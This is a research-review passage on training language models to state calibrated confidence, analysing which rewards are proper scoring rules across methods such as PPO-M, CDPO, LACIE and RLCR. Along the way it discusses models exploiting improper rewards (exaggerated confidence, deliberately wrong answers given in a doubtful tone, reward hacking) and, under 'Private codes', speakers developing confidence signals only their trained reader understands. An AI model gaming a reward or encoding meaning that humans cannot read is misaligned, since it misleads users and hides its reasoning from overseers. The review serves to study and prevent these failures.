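A right answer earns a reward of 2 + 2s and a wrong one earns 2 − 2s. Apart from a fixed bonus for being right, this reward is minus twice the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is the improper score from the opening section.

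The first row has another problem. With w = 2, a report of 0% cancels r from the formula and leaves exactly Δ, whatever the answer. On a hard question where the model's expected score is below average, it can report 0% and receive the average. The reward then no longer favours good answers over bad ones.

Comparing r with a single running average causes another problem, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. All the scores for one prompt can therefore be higher than those for another. This was harmless when the reward model only had to rank versions of one answer. But if right and wrong answers to some prompt score 5 and 3 in the example, both exceed the average of 2, and PPO-C gives the highest reward for 100% confidence even when the model gives the answer no chance of being right.

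A few changes to the formula would fix the example. Setting w to 1 and Δ to the score of a wrong answer, replacing s − 0.5 with s, and subtracting s² gives

r + (r − 1)s − s²,

which equals 4 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and 1 − s² for a wrong one. That is the Brier reward plus a fixed bonus for being right, and its expected value peaks at the honest report. It works only because the scores in the example take just two values, one for right and one for wrong. Real reward models mix correctness with tone, length and everything else that raters like.

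One of the paper's own experiments fits the straight-line analysis. When the researchers kept Δ fixed at its starting value, Llama's accuracy and ECE again added up to between 99% and 100% on all six sets of questions. PPO raises the scores during training, so nearly every answer comes to score above the old average, and a stated confidence of 10 out of 10 then receives the highest reward.

### Penalising the absolute gap

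Two other proposals from 2026 use the absolute gap openly. Sahoo suggests adding to the reward

−|probability of the chosen option − outcome|,

where the outcome is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Sahoo points out that this penalty vanishes when confidence matches the outcome. That is true, but a model has to commit to its confidence before it knows the outcome, when the absolute gap favours a report of 0% or 100%. The proposal aims to discourage inflated confidence, but it rewards inflation whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Sahoo only sketches the idea and didn't train a model with it.

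Ma and colleagues proposed a reward that uses the absolute gap between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, make the same objection to this reward, noting that it isn't a proper scoring rule and so doesn't necessarily encourage good calibration.

Smoothing may still reduce the harm. The report with the smallest expected absolute gap is the median of the target. When the target is a single outcome with a 70% chance of being 1, the median is 1. If the target were instead the share of right answers across many attempts at the question, the median, and therefore the best report, would be close to 70%.

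### Why the calibration error still fell

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* evaluates two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, mainly by expected calibration error (ECE). PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24, even though neither reward is strictly proper.

The clearest example is Mistral 7B after PPO-M. These are its results when it answered without reasoning first, with accuracy plus ECE again in the last column.

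| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.2% | 0.796 | 0.51 | 90% |
| Object counting | 48.3% | 0.425 | 0.51 | 91% |
| Professional exams | 50.2% | 0.372 | 0.49 | 87% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.7% | 0.245 | 0.56 | 85% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 0.116 | 0.53 | 88% |
| SciQ | 88.8% | 0.011 | 0.51 | 90% |

The ECE ranges from nearly perfect to very poor, but the last column hardly changes. The model seems to have stated a confidence of roughly 9 out of 10 on everything. This looked like excellent calibration on SciQ, where it was right 89% of the time, but it was badly overconfident on GSM8K, where it was right 10% of the time. A model that always said exactly 90% would have had an ECE of 0.012 on SciQ, almost the same as the measured 0.011.

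PPO-M thus lowered the usual stated confidence from about 10 to about 9. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO model gave the highest probability to a score of 10, while the PPO-M model gave it to 9. Any general drop in confidence reduces the ECE of a model that is overconfident everywhere, even if its confidence scores are no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

PPO-C had a similar effect on Llama. On CommonsenseQA, it cut the ECE from 0.21 before PPO to 0.05, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.58 or 0.59. The model evidently never reached the extremes that its reward favours, because training was short and a penalty kept it close to the starting model. An overconfident model can pass through good calibration on its way to a badly calibrated optimum, and the researchers may have stopped training at that point.

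Their tests with different values of w are consistent with this. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.070 at w = 0.5, 0.009 at w = 1 and 0.032 at w = 2. On most of the other sets, where accuracy was lower, ECE kept falling as w rose. Scores on two benchmarks of general helpfulness fell slightly with stronger adjustment.

When the models reasoned before answering, discrimination improved somewhat. Mistral's AUROC was then higher after PPO-M than before PPO on five of the six sets, rising from 0.53 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Llama's rose on three sets and fell on three. Combining the two repairs was no better than using one of them.

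### The same repair for DPO

DPO treats the language model's own probabilities as a reward,

r = β log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model),

and fits this reward to the comparisons. The researchers' version, CDPO, adds the two confidence terms from PPO-M to the usual DPO loss. They started from models that had already been through DPO and trained them on the same data with confidence scores attached. As a control, they also gave the models ordinary DPO training on that data.

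CDPO was the most successful correction in the paper. It raised the AUROC in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO version of Mistral. The largest gains came when the model reasoned first.

| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.418 | 0.53 | 0.094 | 0.58 |
| More DPO on the new data | 0.346 | 0.60 | 0.021 | 0.67 |
| CDPO | 0.189 | 0.72 | 0.055 | 0.76 |

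On SciQ, plain DPO on the new data had the lowest ECE, but CDPO was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

CDPO still isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the same comparisons as PPO-M. For a fixed answer with a chance q of being a chosen one, its confidence terms are smallest when

odds of a high score over a low one = odds in the reference model × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

The researchers set β to 0.01, so the exponent is 100. For q = 0.6, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a high score by about 4 × 10¹⁷. If training reached the ideal solution, CDPO would teach a model to give a high score to any answer with more than an even chance of being preferred. One pass through the data at a low learning rate leaves the model far from that solution.

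CDPO's advantage over PPO-M may come from training the language model directly to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. In PPO-M, the reward model learns this distinction first, and the language model then has to learn it from the rewards for its own answers. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. A network represents each reply as a long list of numbers, its activation. They average the final activations of hedged answers and those of the same answers without hedges, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then remove it from the activation h of any new reply before the model computes the reward:

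corrected h = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the correction removes everything along that direction.

The last step of a reward model is usually linear, in which case the average reward gap between hedged and direct answers depends only on the difference between their average activations. That difference lies entirely along p, so full removal makes the average gap exactly zero on the examples used to find p. Hedging can still raise the reward of some of these answers and lower that of others, but these effects cancel out.

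A proper scoring rule wouldn't generally have this property. Suppose a direct answer means 90% confidence and a hedged one means 50%. Under the Brier score, the direct answer scores 0.24 better than the hedged one when it is right and 0.56 worse when it is wrong. The average difference is zero only if 70% of the answers are right. With any other share, removing the whole direction corrects too much or too little, and the method doesn't ensure that 70% of the examples are right.

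Still, the correction does much more than treat all hedges alike. These are the results for Skywork's Llama-based reward model on MMLU.

| How often the reward model preferred | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| A hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| A direct right answer to a hedged one, on questions it could answer | 99.7% | 65.4% |
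| A direct right answer to a hedged one, on questions it couldn't answer | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The last two rows were almost equal before the correction and differ by more than 30 points after it, so the general bias against hedging had hidden some information about which answers were doubtful. However, a language model trained with this reward model would learn to hedge where the reward model is uncertain, which may not be where the language model itself is uncertain.

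The correction did little damage elsewhere, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. It changed which answer a reward model preferred in 257 RewardBench 2 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the previously preferred ones, at an average of 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick "low", "medium" or "high" as the confidence for a right answer. They then measured how strongly these picks correlated with whether the reward model got the question right. For this test, they removed the directions for the three confidence levels.

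| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two, so developers would need questions with known answers to choose α. A correlation also measures only whether confidence rises with accuracy, so a reward model could have a perfect correlation while favouring "high" for answers that are right half the time.

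Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with either correction, so nobody knows what confidence it would learn to state. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction works or merely moves the bias elsewhere, because training leads the language model to write different answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell which it did. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward, then checking how the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of their answers have changed.

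## Rewards computed through a simulated reader

Two methods from 2024 score an answer by what it leads a reader to believe, whereas the reward models in the previous section score it by how it looks. Another language model plays the reader, and the questions have known answers, so the reward can depend on whether the reader's belief was justified. In the first method, the reader only accepts or rejects an answer. In the second, it gives probabilities, and a strictly proper rule scores them.

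### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained one language model, the speaker, using the reactions of another, the listener. They gave Mistral 7B 10,000 TriviaQA questions and sampled ten short responses to each, asking it to show how confident it was and why. They then had a listener, also Mistral 7B, judge each response, prompting it to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to accept any answer that sounded confident. They also blanked out the answer itself, because the listener tended to accept answers it had generated.

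Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of saying "yes" was above 0.66, the median for the training responses. About half of the responses therefore counted as accepted, however many were right.

The researchers ranked the four possible results from best to worst:

1. right and accepted, tied with wrong and rejected
2. right and rejected
3. wrong and accepted

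They then paired responses to the same question whenever one ranked above the other. This gave five kinds of pair, and they used equal numbers of each, 13,785 pairs in total. They trained the speaker on these pairs with DPO for up to 250 steps.

The table shows results for three speakers on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, before and after training. The confidence used to compute AUROC and ECE is the listener's probability of accepting an answer.

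| Speaker | AUROC | ECE | Gave no answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 1% → 25% | 59% → 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 13% → 35% | 56% → 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 13% → 33% | 66% → 69% |

Training on correctness alone, without the listener, raised AUROC only to between 0.58 and 0.65. The models trained with the listener also learned to say "I don't know", although no training example contained that answer. The original Mistral had been right on only 33% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 62% of the rest. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from these non-answers, which are easy for a listener to reject.

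The effect also appeared with human judges. Five crowdworkers who had no part in the training judged Mistral's answers from before and after training, as if a teammate in a trivia game had given them. Excluding questions whose answers they already knew, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 afterwards. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. The test was small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers is statistically significant.

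The trained model expressed certainty through tone and added details as well as numbers. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not enjoy working with such a model.

### What the accept-or-reject label rewards

The ranking doesn't specify how much better one result is than another, but the rules of the trivia game did. Players gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. They lost 1 point for accepting a wrong answer and half a point for rejecting a right one. (The points didn't affect their pay.) If an answer has chance p of being right, the expected points are

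2p − 1 for accepting it, and 1 − 1.5p for rejecting it.

Accepting is better when p is above 57%. Other point values with the same ranking would move this threshold, but always to somewhere between 50% and 100%. A speaker trained on this reward should sound confident enough to be accepted when its belief is above the threshold, and doubtful when it is below. With the threshold at 57%, the speaker gains nothing by distinguishing a belief of 70% from one of 95%. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like the zero-one rule.

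Because the ranking puts "wrong and rejected" above "right and rejected", a wrong answer is preferred to a right one in a fifth of the training pairs. A speaker could earn the full point every time by sounding doubtful about an answer it knew to be wrong, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average. The three speakers don't appear to have learned this strategy, since their accuracy on the questions they answered didn't fall. DPO had only the original model's attempts to learn from, and a right answer was preferred to a wrong one in two fifths of the pairs.

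### Scoring a reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a language model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead readers to make calibrated forecasts when they later face related questions. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient has condition A with 60% confidence can weigh the treatments even though the model's diagnosis is uncertain.

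The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. The first step taught it to express confidence at all. Claude 2 turned each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions into a request for a paragraph on the subject, and Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude then merged the eight into one summary and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs included it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.

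The second step was reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. Calling Claude for every forecast would have been expensive, so two smaller networks learned to imitate Claude's forecasts. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. The reward was

log f(right answer) − λ|1 − sum of all f| + C,

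where f is the probability the reader gives to an answer. PPO maximised this reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step.

The first term is the log score. The second is necessary because the network rates each answer separately and could give several of them 100%. If its probabilities add up to Z, where Z is more than 1, the excess can raise the expected log score by at most log Z, which is less than Z − 1. Any λ above 1 therefore makes the penalty larger than the gain. Band and colleagues set λ to 5 and prove that the reward is strictly proper for the reader's forecast. The constant C can't change which forecast is best, but they found that it reduced reward hacking. They also treated probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to avoid infinite penalties. As a result, exaggeration can raise the expected reward, but only for beliefs above about 99.97%.

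In one of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. It gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun and 25% each to the silencer and the machine gun. The right answer is the silencer, so the model would score log 0.25, or −1.4, if the reader took these numbers at face value. A version trained only for factual accuracy stated flatly that Maxim invented the machine gun. A reader who believed it would give the silencer no chance, for a score of −9.2. Under an accept-or-reject label, the first text would get no credit for mentioning the silencer, because its leading answer is wrong.

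The log score also closes the loophole in the accept-or-reject ranking. A deliberately wrong answer in a doubtful tone earns very little, because the score depends on the probability the reader gives to the right answer.

### The two incentives compared

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model names the one it thinks more likely. The reader uses the stated confidence as the probability of that answer and assigns the remaining probability to the other. The listener accepts any answer stated with more than 66% confidence. The first two rows use the points from the trivia game.

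| | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject points, belief 70% | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accept-or-reject points, belief 95% | −0.43 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Log score, belief 70% | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.93 |
| Log score, belief 95% | −0.69 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The log score gives each belief its own best wording, unlike the accept-or-reject label, which favors the same wording for both. This matters when readers face different stakes. Someone settling a bet may be willing to act on a 70% chance, while someone checking a drug dose may need 95% or more. Readers can apply their own thresholds to a forecast, but the accept-or-reject label builds a single threshold into the model's language.

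A simulated reader that gives a single answer, without a probability, would give the model no reason to hedge. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) comes close to this design. A speaker summarises a text, a listener answers a question from the summary, and the reward measures the overlap between that answer and the right one. A speaker that is 70% sure of a fact therefore maximises its expected reward by getting the listener to repeat it.

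### Results with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues tested the model on new TriviaQA questions, three other question sets, and biographies of people from Wikipedia. Claude was the reader except in the second row. The last column is again accuracy plus ECE, here for the final model.

| Test | Final accuracy | ECE, trained for accuracy only | ECE after step one | Final ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
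|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 | 76% |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 72% |
| Jeopardy (quiz show) | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 | 75% |
| SciQ (school science) | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 | 78% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 73% |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 73% |

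The comparison with the model trained only for accuracy makes the method look better than it should. That model states no confidence, so when Claude was the reader, the researchers counted it as 100% sure of everything, and almost any hedging would have lowered its ECE. Comparing the second step with the first is a fairer test of the scoring rule. The second step lowered ECE on every set, and accuracy rose as well. With human readers, ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.116, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

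On TriviaQA, the model used a wide range of confidence levels, each close to its accuracy at that level, so its low ECE didn't come from repeating its average accuracy. But the last column suggests that it hardly lowered its confidence on harder subjects. Its accuracy fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 39% on BioASQ, while the limit on its average confidence fell only from 76% to 73%. Training taught it which trivia answers to doubt, but it apparently didn't learn how much less it knew about biomedicine. A strictly proper reward makes reporting honest confidence optimal on the training questions, which were all trivia.

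The human readers in this test came from a pool of 117 crowdworkers, of whom 15 passed two rounds of qualification using texts with unambiguous confidence statements. The researchers then dropped five whose judgements often disagreed with Claude's and removed their labels. The rest saw the right answer along with the text, and the researchers told them to interpret the text literally. The experiment shows that careful people can recover calibrated probabilities from the model's paragraphs under these conditions, but not that ordinary users would. Dropping people who often disagreed with Claude also makes the human results less independent of the simulated ones.

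Even after this selection, crowdworkers' readings of the final model's confidence correlated with Claude's at only 0.63. In a small sample that two crowdworkers both read, their readings correlated at 0.89. The difference suggests that Claude and the crowdworkers interpreted some texts in systematically different ways.

### When readers interpret words differently

The proof covers the reader's forecast but doesn't directly cover the model's words. If a reader takes a statement c to mean a probability h(c), the expected score is highest when h(c) equals the model's belief. The model should therefore write whatever its training reader interprets correctly, even if no other reader would. Band and colleagues' design has two gaps between the training reader and human readers, because it uses small networks in place of Claude and Claude in place of people.

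Words for confidence are easier to misread than numbers, though the trained model used many numbers. To score the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list from a 1990 study in which "possible" means 30% and "likely" means 75%. But in the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. For "likely", *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites one study with an average of 72% and another in which the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85%.

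Under the log score, the Kullback–Leibler formula gives the expected loss added by a misreading. If the model uses "likely" for 75% and a reader takes it as 66%, the added loss is only 0.02. If it uses "possible" for 30% and a reader takes it as 89%, the added loss is 0.97, more than the 0.69 a reader would lose on average by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

Readings also depend on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that the same phrase suggests a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Language models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' beliefs about a statement distorted their numbers far more than people's beliefs distorted theirs. If a simulated reader takes "likely" as 90% beside a claim it believes and 50% beside one it doubts,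 some of the reward comes from the reader's knowledge rather than the writer's wording. This is presumably why both methods tell the reader to ignore what it knows. To measure people's readings without this interference, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked 94 people about statements they couldn't check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets.

Training with readers who interpret words differently would push the model towards using numbers, or words that people agree on. Suppose half of readers take "likely" as 60% and half as 90%, while everyone takes "75%" literally. If the model's belief is 75%, its expected log score is −0.63 for saying "likely" and −0.56 for saying "75%". A single simulated reader gives no such incentive, because the reward always uses that reader's own interpretation of "likely".

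Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also account for this variety, but they correct the text after the model has written it. They estimate the spread of probabilities that readers would take from an answer, and correct its average using questions with known answers. They then search a prepared list for hedges with a similar spread, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction. Unlike Band and colleagues' method, theirs also works with models that outsiders can't train. However, the readers who rated the hedges were again language models.

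Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which is larger when the truth would surprise readers more. It would make a poor training reward. When readers agree closely on a perceived confidence m, it is about (1 − m)/(2m) for a right answer and m/(2(1 − m)) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected value is therefore lowest when readers perceive about 60% confidence rather than 70%. The researchers use the measure only for evaluation, and fit their correction by logistic regression, which normally minimises the log score's penalty.

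### Claims that no question tests

The reward in Band and colleagues' method also depends on which questions the reader has to answer. During training, the reader answered one question per paragraph, and the request for the paragraph nearly stated that question. In one example, the model had to write a paragraph about "the type of creature that a tanager is". The reader only has to answer "bird", so the model gets no reward for stating the right confidence about what tanagers eat or where they live.

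The confidence in those other claims comes mainly from the first step, where the summaries attached a confidence to every claim. The penalty for moving away from the first step's model helps to preserve it. Consistent with this, the second step cut ECE by 35% on TriviaQA but by only 12% on the biographies, where every claim counted. The subjects and measurement methods also differed, so coverage may not fully explain the gap.

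Asking more questions about each paragraph would help, particularly if the model couldn't predict them, and would also discourage vagueness. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right but would tell little to a reader who needed a date or a place.

### Private codes

A model and its simulated reader can also develop meanings that people don't share. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of simple shapes so that a listener could pick it out. With a vocabulary of 15 words, the listener from training chose correctly in 90% of new games, and a listener that the speaker had not trained with did so in 80%. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the listener from training chose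 correctly in 94% of games, but the other listener did so in only 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens this speaker used were related to the shapes.

The listener caused the problem by interpreting nonsense with great confidence. Wang and colleagues replaced it with up to 30 separately trained listeners and averaged their choices. These listeners disagreed about nonsense, so it no longer earned a high reward, and new listeners found the speaker's messages much easier to understand. The larger group closed most of the gap, but with it fewer than half of the speaker's tokens came from the vocabulary of shapes.

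A speaker and listener trained together can develop a private code even when the speaker uses fluent English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for a picture, which the listener then had to pick out of two. As they let more of the speaker and listener change during training, the trained listener's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while that of human listeners fell from 92% to 88%. For example, the speaker once chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike wore a hat in both pictures. The trained listener still picked the right one, so the caption must have conveyed something beyond its ordinary meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift.

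A model could also encode its confidence in ordinary-looking phrases. It might learn that its simulated reader assigns a 90% chance of being correct to answers beginning "Based on my understanding" and a 60% chance to those beginning "I believe", and use each opening when its answer has that chance of being correct. The simulated reader would then be perfectly calibrated, but people would see no difference between the two openings.

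Both methods make such codes less likely by keeping the reader fixed while the writer learns. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, fixing the listener raised human success from 69% to 75% for one type of speaker. LACIE also learns only from responses that an untrained model wrote, and Band and colleagues penalise departures from their first model. But a fixed reader can still have quirks for the writer to exploit, as Wang and colleagues' fixed listeners did. LACIE's AUROC and ECE come from the same listener that labelled its training data, so they can't reveal a private code. Band and colleagues' main results use Claude as the reader, and their training reader had learned to imitate Claude's forecasts. The best evidence that either model learned to express confidence in ordinary language therefore comes from the tests with people, which involved five crowdworkers in one case and about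 ten in the other.

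## Scoring stated confidence against known answers

When a model states its confidence as a number, no reader has to interpret it. If the question also has a known answer, a program can check the reply and compute the score without a rater or reward model. This removes the main obstacles to making a preference reward a proper scoring rule. The score depends on whether the answer is right, the developer decides how much the stated confidence counts, no fitting step distorts that choice, and an assured tone doesn't raise the score.

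The reward has to encourage good answers as well as honest confidence, because a language model produces an answer and then states its confidence in it, whereas a forecaster is given an event to predict.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues call their solution RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

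correctness − (c − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the flat reward plus the Brier reward. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, p is fixed, so the reward is highest when c equals p and the subtracted square is zero. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. No choice of c can make up for giving a less likely answer, because an answer never earns more than its own p².

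| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average at a 70% chance of being right | Average at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Damani and colleagues worried that a model might give an answer it knew to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which gets a perfect Brier score. Under RLCR, this response gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with any chance of success gets more on average. This guarantee fails if the developer weights the Brier term more heavily than the correctness term or replaces it with the unbounded log score.

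RLCR changes how much reward an improvement in accuracy earns. Under the flat reward, raising the chance of a right answer by five percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected reward, whatever the starting chance. Under RLCR with honest confidence, going from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. RLCR therefore gives the model less incentive to improve on questions it can barely answer.

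### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that low confidence would often be warranted. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key.

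They then tested the model on 1,000 new questions with both paragraphs present. For comparison, they trained the same model on the flat reward alone, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict when that model was right. The last column again shows the Brier score for always stating the average accuracy.

| HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for constant confidence |
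|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Flat reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Flat reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, OLMo 2 7B | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The model trained on the flat reward stated close to 100% confidence in everything. Training with RLCR instead cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The RLCR model used the whole scale and often stated between 40% and 80%, so its low ECE doesn't come from repeating one number. A model that had only memorised its average training accuracy would probably have been underconfident on the test, where, unlike in training, no paragraphs were missing.

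The other two models did less well. By the Brier score, OLMo 2's stated confidence was no more useful than always stating its average accuracy, and Qwen3's was less useful. RLCR still improved greatly on the flat reward for OLMo 2, whose ECE had been 0.38. The theorem describes only the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for the flat reward. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. RLCR's AUROC also reached 0.78 when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which a stronger model discussed possible errors.

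RLCR's advantage over the classifier was clearer on unfamiliar questions, where results were averaged over six other datasets for the models trained on HotpotQA and over five for those trained on mathematics.

| Results on other subjects | ECE after HotpotQA | AUROC after HotpotQA | ECE after mathematics | AUROC after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
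| Flat reward | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Flat reward, separate classifier | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The flat reward made calibration on these subjects slightly worse than before training. RLCR made it much better, but its ECE was still above 0.2, which is poor. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question outside HotpotQA, the confidence given to the different answers often added up to more than 100%, even though only one answer could be right.

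RLCR also asks the model to discuss its doubts before it states a confidence, so the improvement might have come from the extra reasoning. One test removed the discussion from the RLCR model and added it to the flat-reward model. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without the discussion and the flat-reward model's was 0.34 with it, so most of the improvement evidently came from the reward.

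### Confidence as a bet on a fixed answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trains the stated confidence separately from the answer. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and only the tokens that state the confidence earn a reward. Because the model can't raise its reward by changing the answer, the reward is just the log score, with no separate term for correctness. The researchers clip confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties.

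Choosing a confidence level can be described as placing a bet, in which a higher number means a larger stake. The model states a whole number from 0 to 10, and each step up the scale has its own odds. Moving from 8 to 9 gains 0.12 if the answer is right and loses 0.69 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the answer has more than an 85% chance of being right. Moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.10 if the answer is right and loses 4.6 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only above 98%. The clipping affects only the two ends of the scale, so it hardly weakens the incentive.

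They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on TriviaQA and compared it with several other methods on new questions from the same dataset. Two of these methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, are the fixes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and use only preference labels.

| TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.59 |
| PPO-M | 57.5% | 0.326 | 0.53 |
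| PPO-C | 52.6% | 0.361 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 62.2% | 0.113 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on internal activations | 59.3% | 0.019 | 0.82 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.86 |

Before training, the model's stated confidence was mostly 8 or higher. Afterwards it covered much more of the scale and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table. The model's accuracy stayed the same, as intended. The probe was just as well calibrated, which suggests that the information was already in the model and that training made its stated confidence reflect it.

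The method also worked on questions with several right answers, where each answer got its own confidence. On QAMPARI, a set of such questions, training cut the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. Models from three other families or versions also improved on TriviaQA, though Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.130.

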